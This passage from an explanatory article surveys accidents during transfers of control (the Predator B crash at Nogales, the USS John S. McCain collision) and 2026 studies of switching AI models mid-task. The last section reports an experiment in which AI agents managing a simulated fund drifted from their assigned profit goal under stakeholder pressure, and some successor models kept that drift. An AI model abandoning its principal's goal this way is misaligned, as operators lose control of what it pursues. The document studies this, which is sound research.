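That favours deciding early. An operator who sees a busy period coming can set up the automation beforehand, while they have attention to spare. The students with the space bar couldn't do this, because each press gave them only 10 seconds of automation.

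An operator may have too little time to consider a suggestion, as when a driver is about to hit another car. Itoh and Inagaki tested three kinds of collision warning in a driving simulator: an alert, a steering wheel that became stiffer, and a system that overrode the driver and steered to safety. The override was the most effective, though drivers liked it least. The Army pilots had seconds to respond and risked only a lower score, which may be why forced handoffs showed so few advantages in their case. Vogl and colleagues recommend keeping forced handoffs for emergencies.

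A person with more practice should need less attention to decide whether to turn the automation on or off. Bailey's students had 20 minutes of practice. In the first experiment, their scores on the memory test rose from 50% to 77% over the three trials, so they were still learning during the experiment. The Army's volunteers were professional pilots who had to reach a minimum score on every task before the experiment began. But the two experiments also differed in who noticed that help was needed, so we can't tell from comparing them how much practice contributed. No one in either experiment used the automation for weeks, as people do at work.

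Giving operators more options can help if the options add something useful. In a 2010 experiment by Shaw and colleagues, students controlled three simulated drones either entirely by hand, with a choice of two levels of automation, or with a choice of three. They tracked the most targets with three levels. But the third level was also the most automated, so, as O'Hara and Higgins point out, the students may have improved because they had more automation rather than more choice. To isolate the effect of choice, an experiment would need to add options without adding capability.

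Having more options can also make it harder to remember the settings. The four tasks in the Army experiment could each be manual or automatic, which allowed 16 arrangements. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which people assigned jobs to drones and then planned their routes. Participants did better when the two tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low, which the researchers attribute to mode errors. Someone who tunes each task separately may therefore lose some of the benefit by forgetting the settings.

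### From levels of automation to AI models

Deciding whether to switch probably also burdens people who use AI models, because human attention is limited. Someone who is writing a report with one model and keeps wondering whether another would do better has an extra task, like the students with the space bar. People probably also benefit from switching models themselves.

The sizes of these effects may be very different for people choosing between AI models. Pressing the space bar had one predictable result, which ended after 10 seconds. A user who picks an AI model has to guess how well it will do, and the choice may last for hours. The effort of deciding is then spread over more work, but a bad choice also does more damage, and the user has longer to forget which model is active. Users also often can't take over the task themselves, as the operators could by taking back the joystick. For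 example, someone who asks a model to translate a contract may not know the language.

Kirlik's reasoning still helps to show when a switch is worthwhile. In an invented example, a user needs 5 minutes to choose another model, explain the task to it and check that it has understood. The new model would reduce the user's remaining work by 20%. Switching saves time only if more than 25 minutes of work remain, because 20% of 25 minutes is 5 minutes. If the user is right about the better model only half the time, and the other switches save nothing, more than 50 minutes of work must remain for switching to save time on average.

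## Two accidents during transfers of control: a Predator drone and USS John S. McCain

Handing over a task in the laboratory usually took one press of a key or switch, and the handover worked, but in real systems the transfer itself can go wrong. In 2006, a US border patrol drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot moved control from one console to another. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore about three minutes after steering control moved between two stations on the bridge, and ten sailors died.

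In both accidents, the machine began responding to a different set of controls, though the same people stayed in charge and no AI model changed. The new controls already had their own settings, which took effect as soon as they took over. A similar problem can arise when someone changes the AI model but keeps the instructions and permissions they chose for the previous one.

### A lever with two jobs

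US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used the Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft, to watch the Mexican border. The manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract from a control room at an Army airfield in Arizona. The room had two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew the aircraft from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console.

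The same levers did different things depending on which console was flying the aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the functions of one of them, the condition lever:

| Position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
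| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, stopping the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a position that would stop the engine if their console took over flying the drone.

The safeguard was a checklist that required the pilot to set the levers on the second console to match those on the first before moving control. It also called for a pilot in each seat, and CBP's procedures required the avionics technician to act as copilot and help with the steps.

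### The crash near Nogales

The 24 April flight took off late because the technician couldn't connect the pilot's console to the aircraft. On advice from technical support, the technician swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles, and both then connected. The NTSB later objected that a swap like this may just move an unsolved problem to the backup console.

The accident pilot began a second shift at 3 a.m. Soon afterward, a screen on the pilot's console went blank, and when the picture returned, the data from the aircraft had frozen. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the investigators' factual report, the pilot told the Border Patrol agent that they needed to swap places, and the agent left the room. The pilot checked the ignition and the stability system but, being in a "hurry", didn't use the checklist or match the levers. The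 condition lever on the camera console was still in the middle position, so when control switched to that console, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

This differs from Norman's examples of mode errors, in which someone types or says the wrong thing. The pilot didn't touch the lever. Its position was right for the camera, and the transfer turned that position into a command to shut off the fuel.

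The pilot could still have saved the aircraft. Recorded data showed that the second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after diagnosing the failure quickly. But the console made the failure hard to diagnose. Its main display showed no engine data, because camera operators don't need any. A lower display showed the data among several other highlighted warnings, which weren't ordered by priority. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

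The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and couldn't easily tell whether the second console had frozen too. So the pilot switched off the ground transmitter. Without a signal, the aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until someone restored contact. Switching off the transmitter would have been a reasonable response to a frozen console, but the aircraft had no engine power and couldn't climb. It began the route while gliding downward, and soon dropped too low for the ground antenna to reach it.

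The backup systems also failed. With the engine off, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down the satellite link to save power. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues at MIT, points out that the automatic system for restarting the engine needed that link to work.

The pilot had also phoned an instructor in a nearby building. The instructor arrived just after the pilot switched off the transmitter and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft was too low to contact. It crashed within 100 yards of a house and injured no one.

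### Pilot error or bad design

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control room. The pilot was not fully qualified, and a CBP official who was still in training had given verbal approval on condition that an instructor was in the room. *Reining in the UAS* (Werfelman, 2007) reports that the pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. Pilots of the older model didn't have to match condition levers when they changed consoles, so this pilot may have been more likely to skip that step.

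The NTSB also blamed repeated console failures. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before takeoff on the day of the accident. Staff treated this as routine and restarted the system without finding the cause. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had also accidentally shut off the fuel of a very similar aircraft while changing operating positions, but they restarted the engine.

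Carrigan and colleagues argue that the NTSB focused too much on the operators' errors. They attribute the crash largely to poor design and management, and say that the system should have warned the pilot and blocked the transfer when the controls didn't match. The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because the first of the NTSB's 17 recommendations to CBP was to modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident. The board also asked for distinct warnings ranked by urgency, a fix for the lockups, better emergency training and a backup pilot within reach.

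After the accident, someone proposed a change that would block a transfer when the levers didn't match. The NTSB couldn't judge whether it worked, because CBP and General Atomics hadn't released the details.

Blocking a transfer can be dangerous. In June 2017, the ship *Damia Desgagnés* struck a wall between two locks in Quebec. According to a Government of Canada report, the master hadn't matched the controls for the bow thruster, a propeller that pushes the front of a ship sideways, on two of the ship's consoles, and so couldn't take over. At Nogales, a block with no explanation could have left the pilot stuck at a frozen console. A message such as "move the condition lever forward" would have made the block much safer, since the pilot could have corrected the lever in a second.

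### The McCain's captain divides the work

The McCain had a new bridge system that ran the steering and engines from touch screens. Sailors could steer from several stations, including the helm, the lee helm beside it, and aft steering, an emergency station near the stern.

The captain didn't trust the system. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the system issued alerts on 63 occasions in August 2017. Most were about the steering, and most of the problems were quickly fixed. At about 4:36 a.m. on 21 August, as the ship approached the Singapore Strait, the captain ordered the crew to put the steering into backup manual mode, which turned off some automated functions and gave the crew more direct control.

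Backup manual mode also removed a safeguard. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering. Backup manual mode let any station take the steering without the other's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain chose the mode because it was more direct, and he apparently didn't know that it removed the confirmation step, which the Navy's manual did not make clear.

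At about 5:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. The helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before. The captain ordered the helmsman to keep steering while the sailor at the lee helm took over the throttles.

The change was a sensible way to reduce the helmsman's workload, but making it created work for everyone at the console. The captain hadn't discussed it with the crew beforehand, and the helmsman remembered doing it only once or twice. By then the ship was entering one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

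### Three minutes and nineteen seconds

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, dated October 2017, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm, and the rudder returns to the centre. |
| 5:20:47 | Control of the left propeller moves to the lee helm. |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. |
| 5:22:04 | Control of the right propeller moves to the lee helm. |
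| 5:22:07 | The left propeller slows, but the right one doesn't. |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering takes control of the rudder. |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes it back. |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles. |
| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes the rudder again. |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker *Alnic MC* strikes the McCain's left side. |

Nobody has established who transferred the steering. Three sailors at the console denied touching anything that could have done it. The NTSB found no malfunction and concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering by accident. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) emphasises that the crew could have steered the ship at any time during the accident.

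The helmsman had been holding the rudder between one and four degrees to the right to counter a current. The transfer didn't carry this setting over, so the rudder centred and the ship began to drift left. When the helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened. Both sailors' screens showed which station was in control, but in green text only slightly larger than 12-point type. Neither sailor realised that the lee helm controlled the steering.

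The throttles caused a second problem. At the helm they had been "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moved both. But the crew had to transfer control of the propellers one at a time, which unlinked the throttles. A supervisor transferred the left propeller, then stopped to announce the steering emergency over the intercom. The right propeller was transferred 77 seconds after the left. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to link the throttles again, but investigators found that they had stayed unlinked.

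When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right propeller kept its old speed, which swung the bow further left. Within 36 seconds of the second throttle transfer, the rate of turn rose from about 0.25 to 0.41 degrees per second, though the rudder was still centred.

The rudder indicator was accurate, but the officers couldn't tell from it why the ship was turning. They kept looking for the fault in the steering, which had given so much trouble before. The second-in-command noticed that the ship wasn't slowing as expected, which was a clue to the mismatched throttles, but the captain responded by ordering an even lower speed.

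### The button that brought control back

The helm and aft steering each had a large red button that took control of steering from any other station. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, that the crew would have regained control, and likely avoided the collision, if they had pressed the button at the helm when they first thought they had lost steering.

Many of the sailors believed the button sent control to the stern. Miller and colleagues report that once aft steering had taken the rudder, someone on the bridge pressed the button to help with the transfer and mistakenly took control back. Steering changed stations three times in 26 seconds.

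The sailor in aft steering also repeated the Nogales pilot's error by taking control without checking the station's rudder setting. It was set to 33 degrees left, which turned the ship further toward the tanker.

People outside the ship had even less information. The McCain's crew switched on two red lights, which mean that a ship can't manoeuvre, but didn't warn nearby ships by radio. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, found that the tanker's crew saw the destroyer turning and assumed it would pass safely ahead.

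### What the Navy changed

The NTSB traced the collision to a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with poor training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer steering or propulsion between stations. According to an analysis by Soule, sailors could qualify without showing they could make these transfers. Two of the three sailors most involved had come from a ship without the new system, and the petty officer responsible for training the crew had received at most an hour of instruction. The NTSB also found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely tired.

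The Navy's report puts more weight on the captain's decisions. Senior officers had advised bringing a larger, specially qualified team to the bridge earlier, but the captain wanted to give the crew more rest. The Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if the team had been in place well before the ship reached the strait. That may be true, but the controls were still a problem. An expert crew might have coped with them, but a clearer design would have been easier for whoever was on duty to use.

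The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stay in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. It also asked for written procedures for transferring control and linking the throttles, and for sailors to demonstrate both kinds of transfer before qualifying. The Navy later required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control, and planned to fit physical throttles and simpler screens. Task & Purpose, a military news site, quotes the NTSB's finding that touch-screen throttles "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback" when the throttles no longer matched. Someone holding two levers can feel when one is further forward.

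The Navy also told destroyer captains to use separate sailors for steering and speed whenever they used the system. The McCain's captain had ordered the same arrangement. The trouble came from switching to it close to other ships, with a crew that had hardly practised it. If the duties are always divided, sailors have time to learn the arrangement and don't have to transfer control near other ships.

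Even a routine transfer of control is risky when there is little room for error. Professional Mariner's *Safety alert* describes a New York ferry whose captain tried to move control from the centre of the bridge to one side for a better view while docking. The transfer failed, and the ferry hit the pier. Making the transfer further out would have left more time to deal with the failure.

The Army's pilots got a clearer picture from voluntary handoffs because they worked the switches themselves. The captain of the McCain also chose to make the change, but gave an order that other people carried out on their screens. As a result, the captain knew which controls were supposed to have been transferred, but not which ones actually had been.

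### A drone that climbed as programmed

On 7 June 2016, an Air Force crew in Nevada had just received control of an MQ-9 Reaper, the military version of the Predator B, from the team that launched it. The aircraft began climbing to a preprogrammed altitude, and the pilot mistook this for a malfunction. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash*, the pilot switched the aircraft to its landing configuration to turn off the autopilot, which also turned off the stall protection. When the aircraft stalled a moment later, the pilot missed the warnings because the handover checklist had taken attention away from flying. The sensor operator pointed out the stall, but the pilot added power, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. The pilot had 767 hours on the MQ-9, so inexperience is a less likely explanation than it was at Nogales.

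### Mistaking a setting for a fault

| | Nogales | McCain | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was visible | Falling altitude; engine data on a crowded display | A centred rudder; small text naming the station in control | An unexpected climb, then stall warnings |
| What the receiving side had to match or know | The condition lever | The rudder angle and both throttles | The programmed altitude |
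| Why recovery failed | The pilot cut the link needed to restart the engine | The crew treated the steering as broken and kept moving it | The pilot turned off stall protection, then missed the warnings |

In each case, people suspected a fault in equipment that was working as it had been set. They had some reason to, because one Predator console had frozen and the McCain's steering system had raised false alarms for months. But responding to a wrong setting as if it were a fault can make the situation worse, as it did in all three accidents.

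Checking the settings first would have helped in these cases, but it wastes time when the machine really is broken. In August 2023, the crew of the cargo ship *BBC Africa* moved the steering from one side of the bridge to the centre while leaving the Houston Ship Channel. The rudder swung hard left against the helmsman's actions, and the ship hit another vessel. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025) reports that investigators blamed a failed component, which the crew's tests before departure hadn't revealed.

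Returning control to the last station that worked can help even when the operators don't know what went wrong. It would probably have prevented the McCain collision. The Predator's operators at Nogales didn't have that option because the first console had frozen. This is a reason to switch before the old system fails, where possible, and to keep the old system available until the new one is shown to work.

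### What carries over to AI models

Like the Predator's lever, a harmless setting in an AI tool can become dangerous when a different model begins acting on it. Suppose a programmer lets a coding assistant apply its changes without asking, because the model in use can edit only a test copy of a website. The programmer then switches to a model that can also edit the live site. If the setting stays on, the next change may reach customers without the programmer's approval.

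A switch can also be incomplete, as it was on the McCain. For example, an office might change the model that edits its customer list while a scheduled job still uses the old model and an old copy of the list. A manager tells the new model to remove a customer, but the job emails that customer anyway. The manager may well conclude that the new model ignores instructions and switch models again, which would not fix the scheduled job.

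A checklist for switching models could cover what these accidents suggest people forget:

1. which tools and permissions the receiving model has, and which actions it can take without approval;
2. which standing instructions it will inherit, and whether they still make sense;
3. which jobs are still running on the outgoing model;
4. how to return the work to the outgoing model if something goes wrong.

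People will skip the list if it is long or if they switch often. The Nogales pilot skipped a checklist that was at the console. Software can do most of the checking, since a program can compare permissions and running jobs. It could stop the switch when they differ, show the user the difference, and let them correct it or go ahead anyway.

Two levers match when they are in the same position, but two language models can have identical instructions and permissions and still interpret a request differently. A written summary of the work may help the receiving model, but no setting will make it interpret the summary as the outgoing model would have. Unlike a console, a language model can ask about an instruction that doesn't fit, but users can't count on that, because models in the office-work tests often acted on ambiguous requests without asking.

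The time pressure in these accidents arose largely because the Predator kept falling and the McCain kept turning while people tried to work out what was wrong. Most people who switch AI models can stop the work first. A half-edited report doesn't get worse while its author checks which model is working on it, so the simplest precaution is to pause the outgoing model, make the switch, and check the settings before the receiving model starts. That won't work for a model that is flying a drone or running a service that can't stop, and it won't undo what the outgoing model has already done, such as sending an email.

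## Experiments in which one language model continues another's work

When someone switches AI models partway through a task, the new model receives the record of the work so far, even if every setting is the same. In a conversation, this record consists of the user's messages and the first model's replies. For an agent, it also includes the commands the first model ran and their results.

In 2026, several research groups measured how this record affects the model that receives it. Unlike the older research on pilots and operators, their experiments involve switching AI models, but none includes a person supervising the work.

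### How the record shapes the next reply

A language model doesn't remember its earlier replies, so each time the user writes something, software sends it the whole conversation to continue. After a switch, the new model gets the previous model's replies where its own would be, often with nothing to show that another model wrote them, and it tends to stay consistent with them.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online shopping. Working alone, the small model Qwen3.5-4B searched with short queries and bought a wrong item. When it continued the record of a larger model from the same family, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. Both records listed the same correct purchases up to that point, so the small model improved because it picked up a better way of searching, not because it started with better purchases.

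Bad habits also carry over. After inheriting the small model's record, the larger model mentioned the budget and checked its choices less often, at close to the small model's rate.

Even a meaningless record can affect how well an agent follows its instructions. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier messages with random strings. The more random strings the record contained, the further the agents strayed from their instructions. The researchers concluded that this happened because the agents were matching the pattern of the record, not because the original instructions were growing more distant.

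A model's own earlier replies can also worsen its results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which the user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger effect for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which succeeded on 90% of tasks without its earlier replies and 69% with them. A switch can therefore improve the result simply because the receiving model doesn't see earlier replies of its own.

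### Changing the model for one reply

*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, which another model wrote. The researchers tried every ordered pair of models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

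In the first benchmark, CoQA, a model answers ten questions in a row about a passage, and software compares the words of its last answer with a reference answer. In the second, Multi-IF, the user adds requirements, such as a keyword or a length limit, over three turns, and the last reply succeeds only if it meets all of them.

The switch effect compares the receiving model with itself. If model A starts the conversation and model B finishes it, then

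switch effect of A → B = (score of B after A) − (score of B after B),

where "B after B" means that B wrote the whole conversation. For example, GPT-5-nano met all the requirements in 33% of conversations when it wrote every reply, and in 46% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two. That switch effect, about +13 points, was the largest on Multi-IF. The worst was about −8 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 after GPT-5-nano. On CoQA, the effects ranged from about −4 to +4 points.

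Nine models make 72 ordered pairs of different models. If switching made no difference, about four of the 72 effects would be statistically significant by chance. Khraishi and colleagues found 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Comparing these counts with four slightly overstates the evidence that switching matters, because the eight effects for each receiving model are all calculated by subtracting the same no-switch score. If that score were too low by chance, all eight would look like gains. Thirteen of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF came from two receiving models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all 13 were gains.

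Of the 34 significant effects of switching models, 25 were improvements. But the effect of a switch in one direction poorly predicted the effect of the reverse switch. GPT-5-nano's replies lowered Claude Haiku's success rate by about 8 points, while Claude Haiku's replies raised GPT-5-nano's by about 10.

The quality of the receiving model was also a poor predictor of how well it would take over. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same on CoQA when they worked alone (77.4 and 77.8). Yet DeepSeek did worse after each of the eight other models, while Gemini did better after seven of them. Most of these differences are small, and the warning about the shared no-switch score also applies here. Still, an operator can't use an ordinary ranking of models to determine which of these two would be better at taking over a conversation, because such a ranking is based only on how each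 model continues its own work.

The CoQA results also show how strongly earlier answers can influence the receiving model. The passage stays in the conversation, so the model could check every earlier answer against it, but Khraishi and colleagues suggest that it sometimes treats those answers as settled.

#### Predicting the effect of a switch

Much of the pattern fits a simple formula:

switch effect of A → B ≈ μ + α(A) + β(B).

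Here μ is the average effect over all pairs, α(A) is the influence of the outgoing model, and β(B) is the susceptibility of the receiving model. A positive β means the model tends to do better with other models' replies than with its own.

On Multi-IF, β was +7.8 points for GPT-5-nano and −4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the same model starts the conversation, the formula therefore predicts a switch effect 12 points higher when GPT-5-nano takes over than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. When GPT-5.2 started the conversation, for example, the measured difference was 11.6 points.

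When the researchers tested the formula on pairs they had left out of the fitting, it explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A company with nine models could therefore track two numbers for each model and roughly estimate the effect of switching for all 72 pairs. But the formula underestimates some losses. When Claude Haiku took over from GPT-5-nano, the formula predicted a loss of 4.6 points, and the actual loss was 7.6.

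The numbers also depend on the task. Between the two benchmarks, the correlation was about 0.6 for a model's influence but only about 0.2 for its susceptibility. A model that takes over well when answering questions may take over badly when following instructions, so the company would have to test it on both.

### Calling in a stronger model during a job

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested switching models in the middle of long coding jobs, a more demanding test than changing the last reply of a short chat. It covered 58,000 runs. Each job was to fix a real bug reported in a software project, and automated tests checked whether the agent had fixed it. The researchers used a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one from each of two families: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol.

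They switched in both directions and at seven points. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the starting model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had finished, and the latest was the step by which half had. Runs that ended before the switch didn't count. The receiving model always got the files as the outgoing model had left them. It also got one of four things:

- the full record;
- a summary by the outgoing model;
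- a summary by the receiving model, which read the full record first;
- no record at all.

To measure a rescue by the stronger model, Ganz and colleagues calculate how much of the quality gap it closes:

quality recovery = (score after the switch − weaker model's score) ÷ (stronger model's score − weaker model's score).

A recovery of 0% means the result was no better than the weaker model's alone, and 100% means it was as good as if the stronger model had done the whole job. On average, Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the tasks, Opus alone solved 79.2%, and Haiku followed by Opus with the full record solved 69.2%. The recovery is therefore (69.2 − 60.7) ÷ (79.2 − 60.7), or about 46%. Ganz and colleagues calculate recovery at each switch point and then average the results, which gives 47%. Recovery for the GPT pair was 36%.

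An operator who sees a cheap model struggling would probably expect a stronger one to do about as well as if it had started the job, and to cost less because some of the work is done. With the Claude models, both expectations were wrong:

| Who did the work | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 60.7% | $0.40 |
| Opus alone | 79.2% | $0.72 |
| Haiku, then Opus with the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 |
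| Haiku, then Opus with Haiku's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 |
| Haiku, then Opus with only the files | 72.4% | $0.81 |
| Haiku's work thrown away, then Opus from the start | 79.2% | $0.90 |

Switching from Haiku to Opus midway cost $1.61, while discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. The researchers didn't run the restarts. They estimated the cost by adding what Haiku had cost up to the switch, about $0.18, to the $0.72 that Opus cost alone. This is reasonable because Opus would have none of Haiku's work after a restart.

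By subtraction, Opus cost about $1.43 when it finished Haiku's work, twice what it cost when it did the whole job alone. It took slightly fewer steps, about 27 instead of 31, but each step cost much more because Opus had to process Haiku's long record.

Switching models requires extra computation. A language model's software saves intermediate results for text the model has already processed, but another model normally can't use them, so the receiving model has to process the whole record itself. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found a way to convert the saved results between models of the same family, which could reduce this computation. The receiving model kept 73–98% of its normal accuracy in four of the six pairs, but less than half in the other two.

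The results for the GPT pair were less extreme. Luna followed by Sol cost $0.36 per task, compared with $0.47 for Sol alone, but solved only 67.5% of the tasks, compared with 83.7%.

Switching to the stronger model later was less effective. With the Claude pair, Opus recovered an average of 57% of the gap at the three earliest switch points and 39% at the four latest. The longer an operator waits to switch, the more the cheap model writes of the record that later hinders the stronger model.

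*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with newer models and harder coding jobs. Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of the jobs alone, at $4.73 each. When it took over from the smaller Qwen3.8-27B three-quarters of the way through, with the full record, it solved 37.2% at $5.76 each. When the record was instead in a log file it could search, it solved 50.4% at $2.52 each, still far below its score alone.

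### Why dropping the record helps in only one direction

The best way to pass on the work depended on which model was taking over. This table gives the share of tasks solved:

| Switch | With the full record | With only the files |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku → Opus (stronger) | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Luna → Sol (stronger) | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus → Haiku (weaker) | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Sol → Luna (weaker) | 81.0% | 75.4% |

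Dropping the first model's record helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one and hurt when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences exclude zero.

The likely reason is that the stronger model builds on the wrong guesses and dead ends in a weaker model's record. A stronger model's record gives the weaker model a diagnosis and a plan that it might not have produced itself. Without Opus's record, Haiku had to reconstruct what Opus had been doing, and the average job took 79 steps instead of 58.

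Choi and colleagues found the same reversal in shopping, travel planning and web search. When the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, its average score was 23.7% with the full record and 29.9% with a summary. When the smaller model took over, its score fell from 28.6% with the full record to 14.7% with a summary. The pattern was weaker but still present when they compared runs in which both models had the same successes and failures before the switch, so the stronger model's lower score with the full record isn't only due to inheriting more failed work.

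In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the two models predicted the effect of a switch, with a correlation of 0.93. This seems to contradict Khraishi and colleagues, who found that a model's quality didn't determine how a handoff would go. Part of the correlation arises because the gap and the effect are both calculated by subtracting the receiving model's own score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction. But the two studies also measured different things. Choi and colleagues used some very unequal pairs and let the receiving model do a quarter or more of the work. Knowing that one model is far stronger than the other probably helps to predict the result, even though knowing only that the receiving model is good doesn't help much.

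A stronger receiving model may do better with only the files, the original request and perhaps a short summary, although people often assume that more background is safer. A weaker model should usually get the full background. When a job goes back and forth between the two, Choi and colleagues summarise only the parts that the weaker model wrote and leave the stronger model's parts whole.

This rule won't suit every task. In the coding tests, the outgoing model had the full task description from the start. Ganz and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. Only the receiving model saw the complete task, so switching to the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the quality gap, and switching to the weaker one kept only 31% of it. In a test of difficult web searches, the stronger GPT model recovered 96% of the gap even when given the weaker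 model's full record, though switching cost more than using the stronger model throughout.

### Taking over interrupted work

Dropping the record has a drawback even when it improves the result. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an AI agent at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had another agent take over. Some successors got only the files. Others also got the full record, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed headings, such as what had changed, what the tests had shown and what was still uncertain.

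When one copy of a Qwen model took over from another, it needed a median of 99 recorded actions and results when given only the files, about 54 when given either kind of note, and 41 when given the full record. With only the files, the successor had to reread code, rerun tests and guess why the first agent had made each change.

The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The Qwen successor solved 46.4% with only the files and 52.5% with the full record. The notes raised its score by 4 or 5 percentage points, which could be chance. Devstral solved only 34.3% with the files alone, but gained 15 points from the full record and about 10 from the notes. That fits the finding that a weaker receiver gains more from a stronger model's record.

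KC and Budathoki warn that notes can also mislead, because a note may leave out crucial evidence or the successor may put too much faith in the first agent's interpretation. They told the successors to treat notes as evidence about the past and to check the files before relying on the notes. Passing on context helped most after a failed test and a first attempt at a repair, when the files alone couldn't show what had gone wrong. A useful note would therefore include the failed test as well as the outgoing model's theory about it.

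#### When a cheaper model can finish the job

Since weaker models gain from a stronger model's record, an operator can save money by starting with the stronger model and then switching to a weaker one. Li, Jiang and colleagues looked for the moment when a small model could take over successfully. By then, the stronger model had usually produced a working draft, tested it, and narrowed the remaining work to something specific.

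In one task, the agent had to fit peaks in data from a laser measurement. The small model failed when it took over before the stronger model had worked out the horizontal scale, but succeeded when it took over after the stronger model had worked out and checked the conversion for that scale.

Even an incorrect draft could help. In another task, the stronger model left behind a file compressor that still didn't work, but it had traced the fault to one part of the program. The small model rewrote that part and completed the task.

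The stronger model could not be relied on to judge when to hand over. Given the same instruction to hand over when the work was ready, GPT-5.6 Sol did so on all 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 on 6 and Kimi K3 on none. The researchers therefore trained a separate small model to detect when the work was ready. This cut costs by 66% on average with limited losses in most cases, although that figure counts the small Qwen model as free because it can run on the user's own computer. On the harder coding jobs, one well-timed switch also did better than a router that could change models at every step. With Kimi K3 and Qwen, the single switch solved 72.6% of the jobs at $1.28 each, while the router solved 66.4% at $4.37 each.

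Lei and Huang's *TACIT-Switch* (2026) describes a system that switches in the opposite direction, from a weaker agent to a stronger one. It monitors the weaker agent and decides when to hand over the task permanently. Given the results above, such a system also needs to decide how much of the weaker agent's record to keep, or whether to start again.

### Inheriting a goal

A model can inherit goal drift as well as poor work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit while managing a simulated investment fund. Messages from stakeholders pressed the agents to favour environmentally friendly stocks instead. GPT-4o-mini gave in over 30 steps, while newer models that faced the same pressure from the start almost never did.

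The researchers then had the newer models continue from GPT-4o-mini's record for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

In a related test, the fund was supposed to favour low emissions at first and profit later. Several models that took over from GPT-4o-mini invested new money for profit but kept the environmental stocks it had bought. As with the lever on the Predator's second console, a choice made for an earlier purpose was left unchanged when the purpose changed.

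This was a narrow test. In the first experiment, all the models continued the same GPT-4o-mini record, only ten times each. Most of them also recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where they had to sort a queue of patients. But the results show a risk that testing each model alone would miss, since nearly all of them passed when they started from scratch.

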